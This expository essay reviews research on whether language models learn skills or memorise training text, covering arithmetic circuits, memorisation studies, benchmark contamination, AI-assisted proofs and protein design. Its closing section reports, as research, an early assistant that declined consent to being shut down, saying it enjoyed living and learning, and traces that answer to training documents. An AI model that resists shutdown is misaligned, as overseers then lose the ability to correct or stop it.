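When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1, but they found no such step in the features active during the calculation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and to do sums by a separate process. A page that explains a method might therefore teach a model to write the method out without changing how it calculates. In the slope questions of Ruis and colleagues, where the models wrote out their steps, a page with the slope formula could have helped with the written steps, while the subtraction 11 − 2 depended on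 circuits learned from other text.

The best evidence that Claude has a skill for addition comes from texts that don't look like sums. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, a table of business costs, and academic references. In the astronomical table, one measurement began at minute 6, earlier ones had lasted 38 or 39 minutes, and the model predicted that this one would end at minute 45. One of the references was to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal was founded was 1959, so adding the volume number gives the year of publication, 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

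Predicting the next token in a bibliography can require addition, even though the bibliography isn't about arithmetic. If the model used its addition features to predict bibliographies and tables during training, those documents presumably helped shape the features, which would make the documents indirect evidence for addition. Lindsey and colleagues don't know how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition, or how it identifies the numbers to add.

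The model can also use a sum without stating it. In `(4 + 5) * 3`, the features for 4 + 5 push towards the answer 9, but other features detect the multiplication that follows, and the model answers 27.

### A diagnosis in two steps

In a medical example from the same study, Lindsey and colleagues described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes, then asked Claude which one other symptom it would ask about. Its most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, both signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

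Features for preeclampsia were active even though the word wasn't in the prompt. The pregnancy features contributed most to them, followed by the blood pressure features. The preeclampsia features then activated features for further symptoms of the condition. Features for bile disorders, the main alternative diagnosis, were active at the same time. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the most likely answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of bile disorders. The original answer therefore depended on an intermediate diagnosis that the prompt didn't state.

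A simpler prompt required the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with those for California changed the answer to "Sacramento". Alongside these steps, the model used a shortcut that didn't involve the Texas features.

In both cases, the model could have memorised each link from documents that state it. The skill is joining the links when the prompt doesn't name the middle one. This is useful evidence about biological knowledge, but it is far from showing that the model could predict how an invented species would evolve.

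The diagnosis was also easy, with textbook symptoms. Another patient had fatigue, breathlessness and swollen ankles, and the model suggested asking about chest pain, which is a good question for telling heart failure from a blocked coronary artery. But the features for coronary disease received only weak input from the listed symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had compared the two conditions. In general, they found many rules of thumb working in parallel, some less medically sound than others.

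*Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by He and co-workers on a medical model, MedLlama-8B. Some of the model's circuits detected a patient's symptoms whether the task was diagnosis, recommending treatment or writing a summary. One would expect a skill to be reused across tasks in this way, but none of the earlier studies the paper reviews covered medical knowledge systematically.

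Nobody has yet given a complete account of how a large language model works. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published cases come from that quarter. Even for those prompts, they captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms at work, and the method doesn't explain how the attention layers determine which earlier tokens to use.

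### Partial rules or trigonometry

Nikankin and colleagues, who proposed the "bag of heuristics", studied the individual neurons involved in arithmetic in four open models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of the model's behaviour on each operation. The researchers matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to simple rules, such as "the first number is even".

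In a test of the rules, switching off all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covers by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and usually lowered accuracy less on other problems. Accuracy didn't fall to zero, partly because each problem draws on several rules. Switching off neurons from all the rules that apply to a problem lowered accuracy far more.

On average, the problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons than those it got right, so a shortage of rules doesn't explain the errors. Those neurons gave less total support to the correct answer, which is a kind of failure a true algorithm wouldn't have.

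Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, came to a seemingly opposite conclusion about GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, they found that the internal state for a number a between 0 and 99 follows a kind of helix, which nine quantities describe:

a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

For each T, counting up by T makes one full turn around a circle. On the circle with T = 10, each step is 36°, so a number's position depends only on its last digit. The number 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. Their angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with T = 100, the two numbers' angles add up to 342°, the position of 95. Neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart there, so a small error could turn 95 into 94 or 96, but those numbers are farther apart on the circles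 with smaller T. Nanda and colleagues found this method in a small network that had grokked modular addition.

To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, such as 20 + 59. They then replaced the internal state for that number with one rebuilt from the nine quantities for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2 on average, compared with 8.3 when they inserted the complete state for the right number. A state rebuilt from a standard statistical summary, which assumes no shape, raised the score by 6.1.

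The helix did nearly as well for subtraction. For whole-number division and for solving x − a = 0, the statistical summary did better, so the models probably represent something else about numbers too. Finding a slope takes both subtraction and division, and the helix may explain only the subtraction.

The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest, because one describes how the network represents numbers and the other describes what individual neurons do with them. A neuron that reads the circle with T = 2 will respond to even numbers, and one that reads the circle with the largest T will respond to a range of values. Nikankin and colleagues would count both as heuristics. The two paths in Claude are consistent with this, since the last-digit path uses the information on the circle with T = 10 and the approximate-size path uses a circle with a larger T.

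Researchers still disagree about how the network gets from a and b to a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that it uses a trigonometric identity, but they couldn't isolate that step, and they say the helix method may be one of several in the same model. A large set of partial rules could also produce the sum, and Claude's feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 looks more like an entry in a table than a formula. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the 10,000 sums right, so if it uses an algorithm, it carries it out imprecisely.

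None of the three studies supports the idea that models retrieve whole sums from memory. A correct answer isn't evidence of a skill by itself, because most sums of two numbers below 100 probably occur somewhere in the training text. The evidence for a skill is that models use the same mechanisms for different sums.

### Sorting parameters by how many texts need them

Tracing every skill and memory this way would take far too long. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used the curvature of the loss to try to separate skills from memories in bulk.

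If a model has memorised a passage, a small change to certain parameters can ruin its prediction of that passage, so the loss on the passage curves sharply in some directions. But different passages depend on different directions. Suppose that, among 1,000 texts, one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single text and 0 for the rest, while another has a curvature of 1 for every text (the figures are invented). The averages are

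memory of one text: 100 / 1,000 = 0.1

shared mechanism: 1,000 / 1,000 = 1

A direction that stores a single text is flatter, on average, than one used by a shared mechanism, so ranking directions by average curvature should put shared mechanisms at the top and individual memories at the bottom.

Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature of OLMo 2 7B from about 20 million tokens, using K-FAC, the simpler relative of EK-FAC. K-FAC splits each table of parameters W into components. Each component links a pattern v in the layer's input to a pattern u on its output side:

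size of the component = uᵀ W v

average curvature ≈ λ × μ

Here μ measures how strongly the pattern v occurs in the inputs, and λ measures how strongly the gradients point along u. In three of the model's later layers, the researchers kept the highest-curvature components that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the rest to zero. They needed a list of memorised passages to choose the layers, but not to choose the components.

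The original model recited the test passages almost perfectly. After the edit, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% on passages from the training data, and on historical quotations it fell to 16.1%. Other abilities declined much less, by widely varying amounts.

| Type of task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics that needs arithmetic | 66–74% |
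| Factual questions, from memory | 74–86% |
| Factual questions, with a source to read | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

Arithmetic came out closer to memory than logic did, and slightly below factual recall. In one school problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model's solution matched the original model's word for word, including the correct 80 and 160, until it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220 instead of 260. So it still chose the right steps but had become worse at carrying them out. On a slope problem, it would probably set up the right fraction but sometimes get the subtraction wrong.

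General damage from the edit doesn't explain this. Merullo and colleagues compared the curvature edit with Balanced Subnet, a method that uses a list of memorised texts to decide which parameters to remove. Balanced Subnet harmed the model's ability to predict ordinary text slightly more than the curvature edit did. Yet accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, fell from 67.5% to only 61.0% with Balanced Subnet, and to 44.7% with the curvature edit.

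The result's implications for skills are less clear. The model may have memorised its sums, or precise calculation may need parameters that little other text uses. Merullo and colleagues can't tell which, and mention that a delicate structure like the helix could also look flat on average. Ruis and colleagues found that documents containing the needed sums had little influence on two-step arithmetic, which is some evidence against memorisation, though they used different models. The comparison with logic may also be a little unfair, because a model can still get a true-or-false question right if its calculation is slightly imprecise, while a sum has to be exact.

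The edit affected some types of facts much more than others. Accuracy barely fell on common types, such as the largest city in a country, but the model lost 78% of its original accuracy on the chief executives of companies. That makes sense if the method sorts directions by how widely they are used, since thousands of texts may rely on a well-known fact. The edit therefore doesn't cleanly separate facts from procedures. On a set of harder exam questions, the biology score fell only from 47.8% to 45.3%, while the mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%. Answering the biology questions could involve both recall and reasoning, so the small drop doesn't show which of them survived.

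### Memories and skills form side by side

Small networks that grok memorise answers before they learn the rule, whereas the small language models of Wang and colleagues learned the rule first. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied this order in Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the finished models for memorisation by prompting them with 32 tokens and checking whether they produced the next 32. They called memorised sequences "recited" if they occur more than five times in the training data and "recollected" if they occur up to five times. Two control groups consisted of sequences with similar numbers of copies that the models hadn't memorised.

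In the model with 1 billion parameters, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on the controls by update 256, and the loss on recollected ones did so by update 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By update 10,000, the model's top prediction was right for more than 80% of the tokens in the memorised sequences, almost double the share for the controls. Accuracy on a standard grammar test reached its first plateau at about the same point, so the model was memorising sequences while it learned basic grammar.

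To see why some texts stick, Eichin and colleagues broke down the effect of each update on a text:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity is how much the loss on the text changes when the parameters change. Alignment is 1 if the update moves the parameters in exactly the direction that lowers this loss, 0 if it moves them at right angles to it, and −1 if it moves them the opposite way.

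When the model trained on a memorised text, the update's alignment with that text was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences and about 0.25 for recollected ones, compared with 0.18 for the controls. Updates from other documents had a negative alignment with recited sequences, so they kept undoing what the model had stored, and further copies had to restore it. For recollected sequences, the alignment with other documents was close to zero, so other training happened to leave the relevant parameters mostly alone. This explains how a model can keep a text it has seen only a few times, even though most such texts fade.

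Setting a tiny, well-chosen fraction of the parameters to zero stopped the model from reciting any of the sampled sequences, with little damage to its predictions of other text. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) was enough. This suggests that even if memories are stored separately, reciting them depends on parts of the network that many memories share. Such edits also establish little about where memories are located, since Eichin and colleagues could stop recitation mainly through early layers, and Merullo and colleagues through late ones.

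The study is limited because it used only 32 sequences per group and simulated updates on saved copies of the model without part of the real training procedure. The researchers also couldn't reproduce the exact recitation for 10% to 20% of the sequences that earlier work had listed as memorised, probably because of small numerical differences between computers.

Arithmetic rules seem to develop gradually too. Nikankin and colleagues followed Pythia-6.9B from update 23,000, when it first did arithmetic well, to update 143,000. Partial rules already accounted for most of its arithmetic at update 23,000, and more of the final model's rules appeared as training went on. They found no sign of an earlier method that the rules later replaced, or of a sudden jump like the one in grokking.

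### From one component back to its documents

Once researchers know what a component does, they can ask which training documents taught the model to do it. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, did this for induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head raises the probability of B. It can do this whatever A and B are, so it is a small but general procedure.

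They changed the influence formula in two ways. In place of the query, they used a measure f of how well the head does its job, and they counted only the head's own parameters:

influence on the head = −∇L(document)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇f(head)

They applied this to four Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters, scoring every training sequence from the period when the heads form. The highest-scoring sequences were often hardly readable. They included XML files, mathematical typesetting code, database rows and one text that just repeated "Aczg". These sequences share no subject, but they are full of repeated patterns.

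When Chen and colleagues retrained the models without the most influential sequences, at most 10% of the total, the heads formed later, and repeating those sequences sped up their formation. Removing or repeating random sequences had almost no effect. But in every case the heads ended up about equally strong. In the smallest model, they grew stronger even during a stretch of training when the researchers blocked 95% of the sequences. No particular documents were necessary, because ordinary text also contains repetition, from which models can learn the same thing more slowly.

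Even the influential documents mattered only for their form. The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in the most influential sequences and write programs to generate new text with the same patterns. Adding this text left the heads 10% to 16% stronger at the end of the test period, without measurable harm to general prediction or factual recall. Text chosen with the smallest model also worked on the larger ones.

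The heads also seem to matter for a broader ability, using earlier text to predict later text. Models became worse at this when Chen and colleagues slowed the heads' development and better when they sped it up. The link isn't certain, because the chosen documents could also have affected this ability in some other way.

For the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, Chen and colleagues only inspected the top documents and did no retraining. Their formula also misses documents that help a head indirectly, by improving an earlier component the head relies on. That would be a bigger problem for calculating slopes, where the division depends on two subtractions, which in turn depend on how the model represents numbers.

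## How models do on problems absent from their training data

Researchers have traced only a small number of prompts through a network. Tests on problems absent from a model's training text cover far more cases, but it is hard to be sure that the problems are new.

### What a benchmark score mixes together

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions for comparing models. Most benchmarks are public, and people copy the questions into web pages, papers and code files that end up in pretraining data. Ruis and colleagues argue that developers can no longer reasonably keep benchmark questions out of training sets with trillions of tokens, and they cite several studies that found heavy contamination in common benchmarks.

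Suppose a model has stored the answers to a share m of the questions and can solve a share s of the rest. Its score is

score = m + (1 − m) × s

A score alone doesn't show how many questions a model solved and how many answers it had stored. A model could score 68% by solving 68% of the questions with no stored answers, or by storing half the answers and solving only 36% of the other questions, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.68.

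Researchers can search the training data for the test questions and leave out any that turn up. The software usually looks for long runs of words that appear in both, so it misses paraphrases. In 2023 work cited by Ruis and colleagues, Yang and co-workers found that rephrased test questions got past such filters and could still affect performance. Outsiders can't run the search if the developer keeps the data secret. Many researchers therefore change the test, by writing fresh questions, putting new numbers into old ones or altering the rules of a familiar task.

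### New questions and new numbers

Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI tried fresh questions in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). They had people write about 1,200 word problems, called GSM1k, to match the difficulty of the well-known GSM8K set. Some models did up to 8 percentage points worse on the new problems. If a model scored 70% on the old set and 62% on the new one, the formula above would give

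m = (0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21

so it would have stored about a fifth of the old answers. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text also tended to show larger drops, as one would expect from contamination. But the leading models of the time lost little or nothing, and even the models with the largest drops could solve many problems that they can't have seen.

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and made 50 versions of each, with different names and numbers (*GSM-Symbolic*, 2024). A model that has learned a general procedure should do equally well on every version, apart from occasional slips. Most models' accuracy varied noticeably between versions and was lower on average than on the original problems. Changing the numbers lowered accuracy more than changing the names. Part of that drop may not be due to memorization, because new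 numbers can also make the arithmetic harder.

Mirzadeh and colleagues found a much larger effect when they added an irrelevant remark to problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Remarks like this lowered accuracy by as much as 65 points for the weakest model, and by about 17 points for o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

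This error looks more like a general habit learned from many documents than a retrieved answer. In nearly every school word problem, all the numbers matter, so a model that learns from thousands of these problems could easily learn to use every number it finds, which is wrong here.

### Rare numbers and unfamiliar rules

On the patchwork account, a model should do better with numbers that are common in its training data. Razeghi and colleagues tested this in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), using GPT-J and related models whose pretraining data are public. They counted how often each number occurs in the data and compared the counts with the models' accuracy. GPT-J was more than 20 points better at multiplying by 24 than by 23, a less common number. In the most extreme cases, accuracy was over 70 points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than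 for the least common tenth.

Frequency also matters when the procedure is simple and the same for every input. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a shift cipher like the one in talkie's Python test. GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely one. A program that carried out the shift would do equally well on both. In a follow-up the next year, o1 did much better than GPT-4 but still did worse on unlikely messages than on likely ones.

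In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu and colleagues altered the rules of 11 familiar tasks. One was addition in base 9, where the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. The sum 27 + 62 is 89 in base 10. In base 9, the same digits stand for different quantities:

27 means 2 × 9 + 7 = 25

62 means 6 × 9 + 2 = 56

In base 9, a sum of 81, or 9 × 9, is written 100. GPT-4 and the other models tested did much worse under altered rules like this than under the usual ones, though usually better than chance. Separate questions checked that the models had understood the new rule, so misreading it doesn't explain most of the drop. Models also added better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11.

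A person who normally adds in base 10 has a real skill and would still make mistakes in base 9, but could usually work out the answer by taking their time. These models mostly answered at once or after a short written calculation. The results show that their skill was narrower than their scores on ordinary addition suggested, and that its limits followed what was common in the training text.

Current models cope far better with unfamiliar rules. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like environments that come without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that the model used its actions more efficiently than the human reference on 96% of levels. Kamradt also describes a large improvement in how efficiently the model learns new environments. A model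 that could only follow rules it had often read about would do badly on this test, though the results don't rule out some remaining effect of how often rules appear in the training data.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Researchers can guarantee that a problem is new to a small model by choosing the model's training text, as they did with talkie. They can test frontier models on unsolved problems instead. No web page contains a proof of an open conjecture, so contamination can't explain a correct proof.

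On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, writes that the proof's 17 million lines probably exceed all the Lean code that people have ever written. Independent mathematicians confirmed the steps the next day with several checkers. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that no version is readable by a person. Alpöge tried to produce one, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages.

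*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) says that Alpöge guided the search, starting in a simpler mathematical setting and then moving to one where two ideas might work together. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists in four dimensions is more informative about the role of earlier documents. This theory underlies the physics of the strong nuclear force. A committee of five experts reviewed the proof and reported its findings in Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*. A computer can check whether a formal proof is valid, but people have to judge whether it proves the announced theorem. OpenAI's first version of the theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills theory.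 The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

Douglas and colleagues also found that the construction rests on earlier work that OpenAI hadn't properly credited. Some of the ideas behind the proof were already in documents, even though the finished proof was not. Skill-Mix measured this kind of novelty in short texts, but the right combination of ideas is far harder to find for a proof like this one.

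There are more such cases. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of them came with Lean code. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error.

A sceptic could say that the models find such proofs by trying huge numbers of possibilities and keeping whatever the checker accepts. They certainly use a great deal of computation. The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours* reports that OpenAI used 10,000 AI agents to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. If all of them ran for the full 88 hours, that comes to 880,000 hours, or about a century of work by one agent.

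But a model would get nowhere by trying proof steps at random. If a proof took 100 steps and each step had only ten possible continuations, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to try, and a century is only about 3 × 10⁹ seconds. Lean can reject an invalid step immediately, but it gives no warning when a valid step doesn't help complete the proof. A model therefore has to be good at choosing promising steps, which is a skill by the definition used here because it works on problems whose solutions the model has never read.

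### New proteins

A model's biological designs have to be tested in a laboratory, because biology has no equivalent of a proof checker. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes proteins that general language models designed through reasoning and ordinary code. The goal was to make small proteins that bind to a chosen target, as many drugs do.

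In a test reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to bind to five targets, working from the targets' three-dimensional structures. Specialised biology models then supplied the sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) and chose which candidates to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their target, including at least one for each target. RFdiffusion, a specialised design program, achieved 19% in its original paper, though presumably under different conditions.

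The task in a second round was to write new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. For six small antibodies, 128 of 182 redesigned sequences (70%) bound. The rate was higher partly because most of each antibody stayed the same, which made the task easier.

The first round shows that GPT-6.2 can propose workable shapes, but not that it can design a whole protein unaided. The targets also include PD-L1 and VEGF-A, which widely used cancer drugs act on, so the training text must contain a lot about what binds to them. A model could reuse a known way of binding PD-L1 in a protein that is otherwise new. According to a Japanese news report, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), OpenAI notes that memorisation may have affected some of its computer benchmarks.

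A language model can succeed more often at protein design without having learned more about proteins. Earlier in 2026, Claude designed proteins that bound to 14 of 15 targets, with hit rates of roughly 22% to 35%. Horsman (2026) explains in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude did this by running specialised programs, following a prompt of about 30,000 tokens on how to conduct such a project.

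Models may learn about proteins from what people write about them or from databases of the sequences themselves. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, separates the two using 668 bacterial and archaeal proteins that almost nobody has written about. Tu gave each model the start of a protein and asked for the next amino acid, then repeated the test with the same letters in a shuffled order. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was right 54% of the time on the real proteins and 9% on the shuffled ones. For all the GPT models, the difference was under 3 points.

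If GPT-6.2 has learned little from protein sequences, its designs probably depend more on what people have written about chemistry, physics and biology. That would be a good example of procedural knowledge, but it's an inference from two separate tests, and Tu's covers only obscure proteins.

The latest Claude models could also predict 56 proteins first published in August 2026, after their training data ended. None of these proteins had an earlier relative that was 50% or more identical, so Claude can't have stored their sequences. Claude did better on larger protein families, which provide more examples to learn from, much as GPT-J did better on common numbers. A model that does better on common cases may therefore have learned a pattern better where it had more examples, rather than be looking up answers.

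Predicting a protein's folded shape from its sequence seems to depend more on stored knowledge. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) reports that AI agents did this reasonably well with access to databases of sequences and structures, and much worse without it. *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* (Ouyang) argues that even the unaided successes are mostly recall. A model may therefore have a general method for one kind of biology problem and rely on memory for another.

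### Slips on easy questions

Models that can prove old conjectures still make mistakes that a child would not. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) collects 544 questions that are easy for people, grouped in families of four close variants. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and variants.

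The drop looks alarming, but most of it follows from multiplication. If a model has a 97% chance of getting each answer right, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting four in a row is

0.97⁴ ≈ 0.89

An error rate of 3% is enough to produce most of the gap. If the models had learned only some versions of a question, they would have failed some variants every time and passed others every time, which isn't what happened. Each of the five best models answered every question family correctly at least once in four tries. Their errors look more like slips in using a skill than like missing skills.

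Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the wrong answers to visual perception. This is a share of errors, not of the gap between 97% and 86%, but it allows a rough estimate of how much visual mistakes reduce consistency. If 73% of a 3% error rate is visual, other errors affect about 0.8% of answers, and a model that made only those would get four in a row right about 97% of the time. On these assumptions, visual mistakes would account for roughly three quarters of the shortfall from perfect consistency. Extra reasoning also helped much less with pictures than with text, which makes sense if the model has misjudged a visual detail, such as the steam on a mug, before it starts to reason.

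No one would expect a model to learn to count mugs in a photograph from text, so most of this unreliability is weak evidence about what models learn from documents. The weaker models' errors are more relevant. For one of them, the share of problem families it got right at least once was 80 points higher than the share it got right every time, and an error rate that high is consistent with the model using a collection of partial rules.

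### How much of the credit belongs to pretraining

None of these achievements shows what models learn from pretraining documents alone. Current models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they attempt problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. They then use a lot of computation on each hard problem. A skill in a finished model could have come from any of these stages.

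The case for pretraining starts from the fact that reinforcement learning can only reward an attempt that the model actually makes. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in k tries is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, it has a 72% chance of solving it at least once in 128 tries. Suppose reinforcement learning raises the chance per try to 90%. The single-try score rises from 1% to 90%, so the model seems to have gained a new skill. But the score with 128 tries rises only from 72% to nearly 100%, because much of the ability was there before the reinforcement learning.

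In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue and colleagues compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models solved more when given hundreds. Yue and colleagues conclude that the training mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions the base models could already reach, and made their solutions somewhat less varied.

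*From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. Yuan and colleagues invented functions that change strings of letters. One might double the last letter and another might reverse the string, so that "cat" becomes "catt" and then "ttac". They first taught a model the separate functions, then trained it on pairs of them with reinforcement learning. The model learned to handle pairs it hadn't practised and longer chains of functions. The ability also carried over to a different task, provided the model already knew that task's basic operations. Ordinary next-token training on the same problems had none of these effects.

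The models in *Connecting the Dots* were bad at combining functions after fine-tuning on examples, so this result adds something new. However, the model had to know the individual functions beforehand.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), Charlie Zhang and colleagues separately varied pretraining, mid-training (a shorter stage on selected data) and the reinforcement learning that follows. They trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems, so they knew exactly which operations and settings each stage contained. Reinforcement learning brought real gains, even when the models had 128 tries at each problem, but only on problems slightly harder than they could already solve. On problems that pretraining already covered well, it mainly raised the score on a single try.

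The study also tested whether a model could transfer its reasoning to a new setting, for example from animals in a zoo to teachers in a school. Reinforcement learning produced this transfer when the new setting had made up about 1% of the pretraining data, but failed when there was little or no such data. A few documents on a subject could therefore matter a great deal, even if they are too few to teach the skill, because later training can build on them. With the same total computation, combining mid-training with reinforcement learning worked better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

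These models had about 100 million parameters, and the problems were far simpler than an open conjecture. A developer can also run many rounds of reinforcement learning, each putting slightly harder problems within reach, so models may get well past the limit that Zhang and colleagues found. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis could be far beyond anything the pretrained model would have produced in any realistic number of tries.

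A model that answers without extra reasoning can also seem never to have learned a fact that it stored during pretraining. Dickson (2026), in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*, describes a study by Google Research and the Technion, an Israeli university. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts tested but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. With longer reasoning, the models recovered up to 65% of the facts they couldn't recall directly.

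Dividing credit among training stages by percentage makes little sense if a result needs every stage. Removing any one would lose the whole result, so each could be given all the credit. If Claude had never read any number theory, reinforcement learning would have had almost nothing to build on in work on prime numbers. With pretraining alone, the same model would probably have produced fragments of plausible mathematics but never a complete proof.

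## How models pick up themes and dispositions from documents

A theme has no correct answer to check, so researchers can detect a tendency, such as writing professors as male, only by counting how often a model writes one thing rather than another. To test whether the tendency comes from the training documents, they change the documents, keep everything else the same and count again. They also have to ask about situations the documents don't describe, because otherwise the model could be repeating a memorized opinion.

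Most of this research concerns dispositions, which are tendencies in the model's own behavior, such as flattering users, cheating on tasks or objecting to being switched off.

### Guessing who is writing

A model can predict a text better if it can tell what kind of person wrote it. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, use the word "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that knew about personas could predict the next word by averaging over the possible kinds of author:

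p(next word | text) = Σ p(author | text) × p(next word | author, text)

Suppose that 1% of texts about birds come from nineteenth-century naturalists and the rest from modern birdwatchers. A certain old bird name occurs in half of the old texts and in one in a thousand of the modern ones (the figures are invented). Once the name has occurred, the probability of a nineteenth-century author is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

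The model should now assign higher probability to mentions of steamships and to the opinions of the time, though the text has mentioned neither. A network doesn't have to do this exact calculation, but pretraining favours anything close to it because it lowers the loss.

Minder and colleagues build on the persona selection model, the hypothesis that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many personas and post-training then assembles the assistant from some of them.

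### The assistant that declined to be shut down

Grosse and colleagues traced an answer that seems to come from such imitation. A user told an early version of Anthropic's assistant that an experiment was over and asked whether it consented to being shut down. The assistant said that it did not and that it enjoyed living and learning.

In the model with 810 million parameters, the top 20 texts behind this answer shared short runs of words with it but had little or no connection in meaning. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America, which had grown used to "existing under their own authority". Another was a news story about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing".

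Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) found that the text with the most influence on a 52-billion-parameter model's answer about being shut down was a scene from one of Arthur C. Clarke's space novels. The crew is about to leave behind the ship's computer, Hal, which says it is sorry they can't stay and asks why. One of the crew begins to believe it is lonely. In the second text, which has no computer in it, a man dying of thirst in the desert comes face to face with a snake and tries to stay conscious. This was also the answer whose English sources influenced its Korean and Turkish translations, so shared words can't fully explain the connection between the answer and its sources.

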